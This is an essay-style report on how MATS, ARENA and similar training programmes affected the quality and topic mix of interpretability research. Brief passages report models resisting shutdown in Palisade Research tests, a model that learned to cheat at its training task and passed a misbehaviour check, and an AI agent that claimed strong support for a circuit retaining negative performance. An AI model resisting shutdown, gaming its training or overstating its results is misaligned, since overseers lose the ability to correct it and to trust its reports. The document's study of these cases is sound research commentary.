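The training programmes probably caused about a tenth of the growth in the number of interpretability researchers, but that growth did not necessarily improve the research. No published study seems to compare papers by programme participants with papers from companies or universities, so the evidence is limited to a few programme papers that other researchers have examined closely and some recent tests of the field's methods as a whole. Participants published explanations that others had to correct, and also wrote some of the field's most useful criticism.

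### Four tests of a result

Quality here means four things that other people can check:

- Another team that repeats the experiment gets the same result.
- The explanation holds for new inputs, for the same network trained again from a different random start, and for other models.
- The method does better than a simpler one.
- Other researchers can build on the result.

A paper can do well on one measure of research quality and badly on another. For example, a partly wrong explanation may still lead someone else to the right one.

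Conference acceptance is only loosely related to these tests. It means a few reviewers found a paper clear, new and convincing. But *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers often lack the time to run an author's code. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 1,420 in 2013, so the time available for each paper is unlikely to have grown.

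The publication rates and citation counts that MATS reports are evidence that people notice its fellows' work. They are much weaker evidence that the work is right, because citations can come from researchers who refuted a result as well as from those who used it.

In 2023, ICML accepted a paper explaining how a small network composes permutations, and in 2024 it accepted another that rejected this explanation for the same kind of network.

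### Combining shuffles by multiplying tables

The 2023 paper was *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda. MATS, then called SERI MATS, supported Chughtai throughout the project. The network he studied most closely was trained to take two shuffles of five cards and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

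Chughtai and colleagues proposed that, after multiplying the number tables for the two shuffles, ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back where it started, and the trace is as large as it can be.

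In clock arithmetic, where each table is a rotation, the trace is twice the cosine of the remaining angle. For 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, a candidate answer *c* scores 2 cos(2π(7 + 8 − *c*)/12). The correct answer, 3, scores 2, while 4 scores about 1.7 and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −2.

The evidence for the shuffling network looked strong. Traces from two kinds of table accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only that part of the output, the network's loss fell by 70 per cent, as if they had removed noise. When they erased the product of the main kind of table from the neurons, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing at random. They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups, the mathematical term for systems such as clock addition and card shuffling.

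It was less certain that the neurons multiplied the tables. In the neurons that used the main kind of table, the two input tables accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation, and their product for only 11 per cent. The researchers worked out how neurons could multiply tables containing a single number, but did not explain in the same detail how neurons multiplied the four-by-four tables that the network mainly used.

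Chughtai wrote the code and ran all the experiments, but Sam Marks came up with the core idea for the algorithm and Nanda, who supervised the project, developed it fully, so this gap was not simply a beginner's mistake.

### A rival explanation

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the set-up for shuffles of five and six cards but came to a different conclusion, arguing that the network finds the answer by elimination. They worked at the research organisation EleutherAI, Brown University and the University of Geneva, and their paper does not credit a training programme.

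Take a neuron that checks whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. It adds two numbers:

| Position | Number if the first shuffle moves the card from position 5 here | Number if the second shuffle moves the card from here to position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose the first shuffle moves the card to position 2, and the second moves whatever is in position 2 to position 1. The numbers are −2 and 2, which add up to zero. The total is zero only if the two positions match, so a nonzero total shows that the card does not end up in position 1, and the network can rule out every answer that puts it there. With one such check for each of the 25 combinations of card and position, the network can identify the shuffle.

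The neuron's ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a single neuron misses some of the cases in which the numbers do not cancel. Other neurons with the signs reversed can detect them. This led to the unusual prediction that each neuron should detect these cases better if the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4. They tried this on 128 networks without retraining them. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell, which the explanation based on multiplying tables had not predicted.

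All the shuffles that put a particular card in a particular position are an example of a coset. Stander and colleagues trained networks in which more than 99 per cent of the neurons responded at least partly to some kind of coset. They confirmed that the output scores followed the traces, but explained this as a side effect of counting the cosets that the right answer shared with each candidate. They found no evidence that the networks looked up or multiplied tables, except for the simplest kind, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even.

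The 2023 paper therefore had a mixed result on the first of the four tests. Its measurements of the output held up, but another team could not reproduce its evidence for the central step. The disagreement was friendly. Chughtai discussed the work with his critics, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### Both explanations were incomplete

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The tables in Chughtai's explanation move a small set of points around. With five cards, the main kind of table moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space exactly as the shuffle moves the cards. Each neuron uses one pair of these points. This explains why a neuron uses only one kind of table, as the first team had seen, and treats all the shuffles in a coset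 alike, as the second had seen.

It also solved the 2023 paper's puzzle of why networks learned one kind of table much more often than another with the same dimensions. The more common kind needs at least five points, and the other needs at least ten. With one neuron for each ordered pair of points, the first requires 25 neurons and the second 100.

Wu and colleagues then used an unusually strict test. They turned each explanation into a program that tries to prove how often the network must be right:

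1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. If the lead is larger than the possible reduction, the real network must also be right on that input.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the real network can reduce that margin by at most 3, the real network must answer correctly. An explanation that leaves too much unspecified allows for a reduction larger than the margin, so it can't guarantee a correct answer.

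The researchers trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. For most networks the guarantee was either near 100 per cent or zero, so the average was 50.4 per cent. The explanation based on cosets gave a guarantee of zero for every network, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the one based on multiplying tables either.

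Many of the networks with no guarantee departed from the new explanation in ways the researchers could identify, so the test helped them find where their understanding was incomplete. But a guarantee of zero is not strong evidence that an explanation is false, since the program's assumptions may have been too cautious. The coset explanation still describes something real about the neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated some of the earlier experiments on a network that could not have worked the way the coset explanation required, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing those experiments was therefore weaker support for the explanation than it had seemed, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

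This correction came partly from MATS, the same programme as the original paper. The team did some of the research during the programme, according to the acknowledgements, which don't identify who among the four authors took part. Wilson Wu was at the University of Colorado Boulder, and the other three described themselves as independent.

Later researchers have used both ideas. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified network each neuron settles on one kind of table, together with its mirror image. The proof requires that the network train on every possible input and that its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. It supports what Chughtai and his co-authors observed in individual neurons, but not their claim that the network multiplies the tables.

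Cosets were also useful for clock addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that neurons respond to approximate cosets. They argued that networks previously thought to use different algorithms all use versions of the same one, and suggested testing whether this also holds for other groups.

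The 2023 paper's central claim held up poorly when others tried to reproduce it, but the paper was a good starting point for further research. It took 20 months and two more teams to get from the first explanation to one that covered about half the networks.

### Why quality may have suffered

Stephen Casper was among the critics who warned about weak evaluation in 2023. Wu and colleagues cite his critique of interpretability research when they write that many researchers judge explanations by intuition. Casper had given Chughtai and his co-authors feedback on their manuscript, so at least some programme participants were in contact with the field's critics.

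The group-operations papers support his concern. Stander's team knew every possible input and could draw on more than a century of mathematics about shuffles, but still found it very hard to be confident in their conclusions. Someone studying a language model has neither advantage. If a plausible but incomplete explanation can pass several tests in a network this small, similar mistakes in larger models are probably common and harder to find.

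Many newcomers began with toy tasks. Errors in this work are easier to discover, because another team can train the same network with little compute and check every input. But even a correct explanation may reveal little about the models people use.

Selected examples are also a problem in work on language models. Redwood's "streetlight interpretability" was one form of this problem, and stopping after explaining a single model is another. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how networks develop during training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually do not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, or in a copy trained from a different random start.

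Short projects leave little time to check whether a finding holds in other models. Nanda's scholars had 12 weeks for the research phase in 2025, and a pair that finds a circuit in week eight has to choose between testing it on a second model and writing the paper, which brings most of the reward. Chughtai did examine 50 random starts for the five-card network, but such a network takes little compute to retrain. Newcomers studying a language model usually lack the compute to retrain it.

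These pressures affect the whole field, because doctoral students and company researchers also have deadlines and prefer clean examples. The programmes may have increased the pressures by bringing in many people who needed a first publication within months. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple probes?

Sparse autoencoders made it easy to produce similar papers. A newcomer could change the training method slightly, show that the new autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations more accurately, and present some features that seemed interpretable. Neither result shows that the autoencoder lets anyone do something they couldn't do before.

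Comparing an autoencoder with a simple probe is a more direct test of whether the autoencoder helps. Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a sentence is about politics. She can train a probe directly on the model's internal values, or on a few of the features an autoencoder extracts from them. If both probes get the same examples and the direct one does just as well, the autoencoder has not helped with this task, though it might still help a person understand what the probe responds to.

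*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) applies this kind of comparison to many datasets, and its results show why one is not enough. On one of the easy datasets, all nine reported scores were at least 0.991, so that dataset could hardly distinguish between methods. On a harder one, the scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.856. A newcomer who picked the easy dataset could truthfully report that an autoencoder worked almost perfectly without learning whether it was needed.

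Nanda had encouraged many newcomers to use autoencoders, so his 2025 warning about wasting effort on them probably raised standards more than the same advice from an outside critic would have.

### An illusion in activation patching

Participants also found faults in methods that experienced researchers were using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda, showed that activation patching can make part of a network seem to hold information that the network does not normally use there. Makelov and Lange both listed SERI MATS as their affiliation on the paper.

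The problem arises when a researcher patches a single direction in a layer's internal values instead of the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated it with a network that simply copies its input. For an input *x*, the three hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

The output ignores *h*₁, and *h*₂ is always zero, so only *h*₃ carries the input to the output.

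We now run the network on 3 and patch in hidden values from a run on 7, but only along the direction that mixes *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The two runs differ along that direction because *h*₁ is 3 in one and 7 in the other. The patch splits this difference of 4 equally between *h*₁ and *h*₂, changing the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

The patch changed the answer exactly as it would if that direction carried the input, though the network never uses it that way. The difference came from *h*₁, which has no effect on the answer. The patch moved part of that difference into *h*₂, which does affect the answer but normally stays at zero.

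The same thing can happen in a language model because many directions in its neuron layers don't affect later layers. In GPT-2 small, each neuron layer has 3,072 values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions, or three quarters of the total, have no effect on the output.

The researchers looked for an illusion of this kind in the task with John and Mary. In a neuron layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little, they used an automatic method to find the direction that most changed the model's answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100 per cent means that, on average, the model preferred the wrong name.

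| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction, after a similar removal | 127.5% | 63.1% |

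Patching one direction in the neuron layer had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, which is suspicious. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses it. Other researchers can run the same check in a few minutes.

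The paper also helped explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact in a language model by changing a layer that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can create a new path to the answer, much as a misleading patch does.

Other researchers disputed how general the problem was. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, argued that even a good explanation could count as an illusion under the original paper's definition. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but also wrote that the paper had moved the field forward. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that in their three-value network, which direction counts as the real one depends on how one describes the hidden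 values. The check is still useful, but failing it may not be enough to reject an explanation.

### How to get a different score for the same circuit

Chughtai later helped test how researchers score circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), written with Joseph Miller of FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, and William Saunders. Chughtai and Saunders described themselves as independent, and the paper listed no MATS affiliation, so it is better evidence of what a former participant did later than of what a programme produced.

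A faithfulness score measures how much of a model's performance survives when a researcher disables everything outside a proposed circuit. To calculate one, she has to make at least six decisions. For example, she can disable whole attention heads or only the connections between them, and replace their values with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. The options that Miller and colleagues list can be combined in 384 ways, though not all would make sense for every circuit. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same set of choices.

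A circuit's score can depend on whether a researcher tests it by disabling heads or connections. Suppose a proposed circuit has three heads, and the first is supposed to affect the third only through the second. If the researcher disables every head outside the circuit, the first head can still send information directly to the third. The score may be high partly because of this connection, which the proposed circuit doesn't include. If she instead disables every connection outside the circuit, the first head can no longer bypass the second, and the score may fall.

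The team that explained indirect object identification described its circuit in terms of connections but tested it by disabling heads. When Miller and colleagues varied the tests for this circuit and others, including one Nanda helped find, seemingly minor changes often led to very different scores. A score of 90 per cent from one paper therefore can't be compared with 80 per cent from another unless both used the same test.

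They also released software that runs many versions of the test quickly, so a newcomer can now find out in an afternoon whether a circuit scores well only under the most favourable conditions.

### Circuits that change with the examples

Results depend on the prompts as well as the test. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to the next. Automated circuit-finding methods inherit this variation and add to it, so small changes to the data or settings produce very different circuits.

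Suppose patching an attention head has an effect of 0.9 on half of all possible prompts and 0.1 on the other half, and a researcher includes in her circuit any head whose average effect is above 0.5. If six of her ten prompts are of the first kind, the average is 0.58 and she includes the head. If only four are, the average is 0.42 and she leaves it out, even though the model is the same. Testing a second set of prompts would reveal the problem, and so would reporting how much the effect varied across prompts.

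*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same weakness, noting that replacing examples with others that mean the same thing can substantially change the resulting circuit. Researchers throughout the field use the affected methods, so these findings cast doubt on many papers from companies and universities as well as many from the programmes.

Published circuits are still useful as test cases. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) evaluates automatic methods on four of them, including the greater-than circuit from REMIX, and on artificial networks whose computations are known in advance. It also tests the published circuits themselves, with no assumption that they must perform better than the alternatives. Researchers are therefore still checking whether the greater-than paper was right, even as they use its circuit.

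### Can other people run the code?

Bai and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University examined 30 interpretability projects and their code. AI agents had carried out ten replications of known results and ten open-ended research projects, and people had written the other ten. An AI evaluator ran each project's code and went through a checklist, and one of three researchers from the team independently did the same.

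More than 90 per cent of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility problem. At most two had none, so at least eight of the ten human projects had one. The problems were often modest, such as a missing package or a file that would not open. The evaluator also ran three times, and a project had to pass every time, which made failures more likely. Others can rarely just run shared code, but the conclusions drawn from it may still be right.

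University work had these problems too. One of the human projects was a method for erasing concepts from language models, by a team that included David Bau, who leads a university lab. The evaluator found that the public code lacked the scripts for some of the tests reported in the paper. Those results may well be correct, but an outsider would have to rewrite the scripts to check them.

One of the AI agents made a more serious mistake when trying to replicate the work on indirect object identification. The circuit it tested retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning that on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent still concluded that the evidence strongly supported its explanation. This matters for newer participants because Nanda encourages them to use language models for code and writing. A newcomer who knows the original paper's answer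 could easily miss such an error in an otherwise polished report.

The human experts spent an average of 2.2 hours checking each project, and often more than three on the human ones. The AI evaluator usually took about an hour to check a human project. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had identified and another 51 that they had missed. Programmes could run a check like this on every paper before a round ends.

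### Programme papers and everyone else's

None of these studies separates programme papers from the rest, so they cannot show whether the programmes raised or lowered the average quality of the field's research. The well-known cases are not a fair sample either. Other teams examined the group-operations paper because it was interesting and had appeared at a major conference, but few people will spend months checking a two-week sprint or a capstone project. Most mistakes in such projects probably go unnoticed.

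Average quality can also fall while the number of good results rises. In an invented example, a field grows from 20 papers a year to 100, while the share of sound papers falls from 60 to 40 per cent. It then produces 40 sound papers a year instead of 12, but also 60 unsound ones instead of eight, and experienced researchers have to spend more time telling them apart. The programmes' supporters and critics could therefore both be right.

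Programme participants produced some attractive explanations that others had to correct, but they also found problems in existing work. Makelov and Lange, for example, exposed a weakness in a widely used method while they were at MATS. Training and good mentors did not guarantee a correct result, since Chughtai had both for his first paper. An experienced researcher supervised each of these projects. Beginners working alone from the problem list typically had less help, and there is no comparable evidence about the quality of their work.

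A proper comparison would match programme papers with others from the same year and subject, and hide the authors' names from the assessors. With 50 papers in each group and more than three hours for each paper, the checking alone would take one person at least eight weeks. If about half the papers in each group failed a given test, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 20 percentage points, so only a larger gap would be convincing.

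The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a programme paper. The paper by Wu, Jaburi and their co-authors was only partly a MATS project, and Chughtai wrote his paper on faithfulness scores after his time as a scholar. Finally, the researchers would need a finer measure than whether a project has any reproducibility problem, because nearly every project would have one, regardless of who did it.

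## Whether the programs drew too many people into one topic

Many newcomers might have done more good by studying something else, even if all their papers were correct. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses at the French organisation EffiSciences, argued this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He called interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers. It was very good at recruiting technical people, but he thought most of them should then have moved on to other work.

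The complaint combines three claims that need different evidence: that too many newcomers chose interpretability, that those who chose it studied the wrong problems, and that they took places and money from other safety research.

### Fourteen of sixteen projects

Segerie cited the ARENA round that ended in June 2023, in which 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. The subject took up a third of the taught days, so a proportionate number would have been about five. All the students at three bootcamps that Segerie's organisation had run started out interested in interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie admitted that he had steered too many people towards the subject himself.

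Someone who ran that ARENA round and then joined Nanda's MATS stream objected in a comment on Segerie's post that the projects were meant to give people practice in engineering and group work, and that ARENA had not originally planned to push for safety topics at all. According to the comment, many participants picked interpretability because they had spent weeks around people doing interesting work on it. By the end, participants' opinions of interpretability had changed in both directions, while their opinions of technical safety research as a whole had improved more consistently.

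A course project doesn't commit anyone to a career, so the 14 projects are weak evidence about what participants did later. But the organiser's explanation supports part of Segerie's complaint, because it suggests participants followed the lead of the researchers around them rather than comparing safety topics.

Some of interpretability's defenders agreed that it probably drew too many newcomers. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo rejected most of the argument in his reply to Segerie, but thought the figures showed that junior researchers were probably giving the subject too much weight. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda called it probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He attributed its popularity to the romance of understanding an alien mind, the low computing requirements, and teaching material, including ARENA's exercises and his own guides, that was better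 than what newer safety subjects had. He still wanted more people in the field, because AI safety as a whole had far too few and some people were much better suited to interpretability than to anything else.

If Nanda is right about the teaching material, the entry routes may have affected what newcomers studied more than how many arrived. Someone who was certain to enter AI safety anyway could still have chosen a topic because it had a good set of exercises.

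### How Segerie's arguments aged

A crowded subject is a problem only if the next newcomer would be more useful elsewhere. Segerie tried to show that this was the case by going through Nanda's list of 20 "theories of impact", ways interpretability might reduce the danger from AI. He rejected most of them, and later research is relevant to several of his reasons.

Segerie thought that detecting deception by looking inside a model was out of reach, and that reading the model's written reasoning would be much easier. This depended on the hypothesis that the first human-level systems would have to do much of their thinking in readable English. The researcher who proposed the hypothesis gave it a 20 per cent chance, while Segerie put it nearer 60.

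A case that Nanda described to Wiblin supports him. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had shown models resisting shutdown while they worked through maths problems. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' reasoning and found they were trying to finish the problems. When he told them allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance fell to zero, and the team ended the project without using any interpretability tools. Reading a model's reasoning will not always be enough, because models sometimes give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer, and some have begun to write in shorthand.

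Segerie's argument about chess was weaker. He doubted that researchers could learn anything new by looking inside a network, and cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero in which researchers had looked only for concepts people already knew. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues later extracted unfamiliar strategic ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions.

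Segerie reviewed the post more than a year after publishing it. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models through their internal activations. He thought he had probably been wrong to warn that useful results would be too dangerous to publish, and he regretted dismissing the value of scientific understanding. But he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and he still thought too many junior researchers had chosen the subject.

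Other readers were divided. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* "largely a good, well-argued post" but disagreed with it. One commenter on the original post wrote that its claim about deception was no longer true in 2025, citing an OpenAI study of a model that had learned to cheat at its training task. The model passed the main test for misbehaviour, but a sparse autoencoder showed increased activity in a feature associated with a toxic persona. That is a useful warning sign, but it is far from reliable detection of a model that deceives on purpose.

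### Fast feedback and cheap failures

Ngo mainly objected that Segerie judged basic research by uses people could already imagine. Ngo argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo advised looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give rapid feedback.

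Rapid feedback also helps people learn to do research. A beginner can test several guesses about a network in a day, while someone who drafts a policy proposal may wait years to learn whether it helped. Another commenter on Segerie's post thought that interpretability was almost the only subject in which junior researchers could be productive, and that even if the results were useless, it would supply endless puzzles for learning technical machine learning.

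A mentor in MATS's winter 2023–24 round made a similar point when Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reviewed the round for MATS. The mentor said that becoming a good researcher partly means putting in the hours, even if some of them go into projects that fail. The work also shows people whether it suits them. Jay Bailey, who made the spreadsheet of Nanda's problems, went through Nanda's training in winter 2022–23 but did not get a place in the research phase. He said the experience had helped him work out whether he wanted to pursue interpretability in the long term.

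The field as a whole may gain from many attempts as well. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described its interpretability work as a bet on creating new abilities that later safety methods could use. Suppose that a two-week project has a 1 per cent chance of producing such a tool. The chance that at least one of 200 projects succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent,

at a cost of about eight years of one person's work. These numbers are invented, but they show why a young field can afford a lot of failures.

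This works only if the attempts differ. If the 200 beginners try variations on 20 ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the chance of at least one success falls to about 18 per cent. The best argument for having so many newcomers is therefore weaker when they crowd into one technique, as many did with sparse autoencoders.

Another commenter questioned whether understanding leads to safety, citing superconductors. A theory of how they work might not help anyone design one that is easy to manufacture, and manufacturers can make progress without it. By the same reasoning, researchers should ask which facts about a network would help make it safe. Segerie told Ngo that he had never wanted interpretability research to stop, only for people to consider other subjects too.

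How well the skills transfer is also uncertain. Running controlled experiments and doubting neat results are useful in almost any empirical safety work, and Rajamanoharan's study of shutdown needed both. But MATS analysed its summer 2026 selection and found that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill. Mentors in control and oversight, which aim to keep AI systems in check even if they misbehave, put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. The analysis covers whom mentors chose rather than who did well, but it suggests that a strong interpretability scholar may not be the first choice for a neighbouring subject.

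### From complete explanations to useful ones

Newcomers could also have chosen the wrong problems within the right field. One commenter on Segerie's post complained that explanations of parts of a model usually preserved so little of its performance that a far smaller model would do better, even though researchers had selected cases that were easy to explain.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, describes growing concern that much of the field's work has had no practical impact. It proposes judging research by whether it helps someone make a concrete decision outside interpretability. The co-authors include Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have written about the field's roots in university language research, so the concern extends well beyond the training programmes.

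Nanda's growing pessimism about complete explanations also changed what he expected the field to achieve. Wiblin summarised the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". By 2025 Nanda thought no approach, including interpretability, could guarantee that a network was not deceptive, and he saw interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards to use together.

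Which projects are worth a beginner's time depends on the aim of the research. A small circuit with no practical use is still a step towards a complete explanation of a model, but a project meant to be moderately useful soon has to help with a particular problem. In that case, a newcomer can reasonably ask whether an evaluation would help more.

In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers try the simplest method on such a problem first, then measure whether more complicated methods do better.

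Spotting harmful requests is a good example. In the team's experiments, linear probes did this better than more sophisticated methods, and were 99.9 per cent accurate even when users had found ways around a model's normal refusals. Monitoring with a second language model might cost 100 times as much. If 100 of every million requests are harmful and the probe is wrong about 0.1 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests, it would flag nearly all the harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten alarms would be false, but the second model would then have to check only about 1,100 requests instead of a million. The probe is useful here even though it doesn't explain how the model recognises harm.

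*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this standard will push understanding out of the field. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but the results are judged against those of methods that skip that work. Projects will survive if they do better in that comparison, whether or not they explain anything. The objection is strongest for early research. The first studies of induction heads might well have failed a practical test, yet later researchers found them useful for years.

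Nanda's advice to newcomers in 2025 reflected the new aims. He told them to start with projects of about two weeks rather than read 20 papers first, and said they could abandon a project if they had learned from it. For his MATS stream, he wanted "model biology", the study of a model's high-level traits, or work that put interpretability to practical use. The stream's 2026 description had the same emphasis.

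### What interpretability may have displaced

MATS knew that it could affect the balance of research in AI safety. In winter 2023–24 it had about 60 scholars, and it estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. Rocket and colleagues wrote that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally change the field's make-up.

Few of the scholars seem to have left another safety project to join. Only about 37 per cent said they would have been doing alignment research that winter without MATS, and some of that research would have been on interpretability anyway. The interpretability streams more clearly took places from other subjects, because MATS could not afford all the scholars its mentors wanted.

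Segerie also worried about rejected applicants. He wrote that the interpretability streams were among the most competitive at MATS, and that people who were turned away became disappointed and lost motivation. Individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of their applicants that winter, but MATS did not say which mentors had the lowest and highest rates. Nobody has counted how many rejected applicants gave up on AI safety, or how many would have succeeded in a less crowded subject.

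Offering fewer places in interpretability would not necessarily have helped other subjects. Ngo thought people chose interpretability mainly because no alternative looked as promising to them, and he asked critics to make a clear case for one. To take up another subject, beginners would also have needed exercises, software and suitable first problems. ARENA supplied some of these for evaluations when it added a week on the subject in 2024.

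### Interpretability's share of MATS

The available figures cover only two consecutive rounds.

| Round | Size | What MATS counted | All interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | – | Final projects | – | About 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 scholars | Presentations | 52% | 37% |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 scholars | No share published | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | About 120 fellows | No share published | – | – |

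The much-quoted 52 per cent covers every kind of interpretability and counts presentations, not scholars or mentors. The comparable figures for mechanistic interpretability, first a fifth and then 37 per cent, suggest that its share rose sharply within a few months. When Segerie published his post in 2023, mechanistic interpretability was less dominant at MATS than at ARENA. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a third of that summer's projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models could do, a larger share than for mechanistic interpretability.

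After the winter round, Rocket and colleagues said that mechanistic interpretability had been relatively over-represented and that they planned to reduce its share in the next round in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. According to MATS, that next round had 40 mentors, including at least four in governance. By 2026, applicants could choose tracks in policy, technical governance, theory and computing infrastructure as well as empirical research. MATS broadened its subjects, but without later figures outsiders cannot tell how far interpretability's share fell.

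The share of scholars working on mechanistic interpretability could fall without the number falling. If 37 per cent of the 63 winter scholars worked on it, that was about 23 people. The same 23 would make up 26 per cent of a round of 90 and 19 per cent of a round of 120. Nanda's own research phase had ten people in winter 2023–24, or 16 per cent of the round, and was planned to have about eight in summer 2026, or 7 per cent.

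### Alumni who changed subject

If interpretability is a good training ground for other safety work, many alumni should have moved on to that other work. The published results of MATS's 2025 alumni survey do not show whether respondents changed topic. Someone who moved from circuits to evaluations and someone who stayed with circuits could both appear as working at an AI safety organisation.

Joseph Bloom's work now extends beyond interpretability, and ARC Evals hired people from Redwood's programmes, while seven of Nanda's former scholars were still doing interpretability at leading AI companies in 2025. Nobody has published what the other participants work on, so the share who stayed in interpretability is unknown.

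MATS could use its existing list of fellows' publications to estimate how often people change research topics. It could classify each person's first and most recent papers by subject, then compare interpretability scholars with those who started in other streams. The estimate would miss people who stopped publishing, including many who went into government or engineering, but it would be far better evidence than a handful of careers.

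### Correcting course or following mentors

ARENA and MATS responded fairly quickly. ARENA added its week on evaluations the year after Segerie's post. MATS announced its plan to cut mechanistic interpretability after the following winter's round, even though the subject was still very popular with prospective scholars and mentors. Segerie later welcomed the broader range of topics at both. His post may have contributed, but evaluations and governance were also growing for other reasons, and neither programme seems to have credited him.

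Within the interpretability streams, mentors set the research direction. Nanda's scholars turned to practical problems when he did, while Lee Sharkey's scholars still look for ways to decompose whole networks. This variety protects the field if one mentor is wrong, but it also makes a newcomer's research topic depend heavily on which mentor accepts them.

The written material took longer to catch up. People kept signing up for problems on Nanda's 2022 list for months after he stopped recommending it. A scholar who chose an outdated problem would probably have learned this at the next weekly meeting, but someone working alone had to notice the warning at the top of the page.
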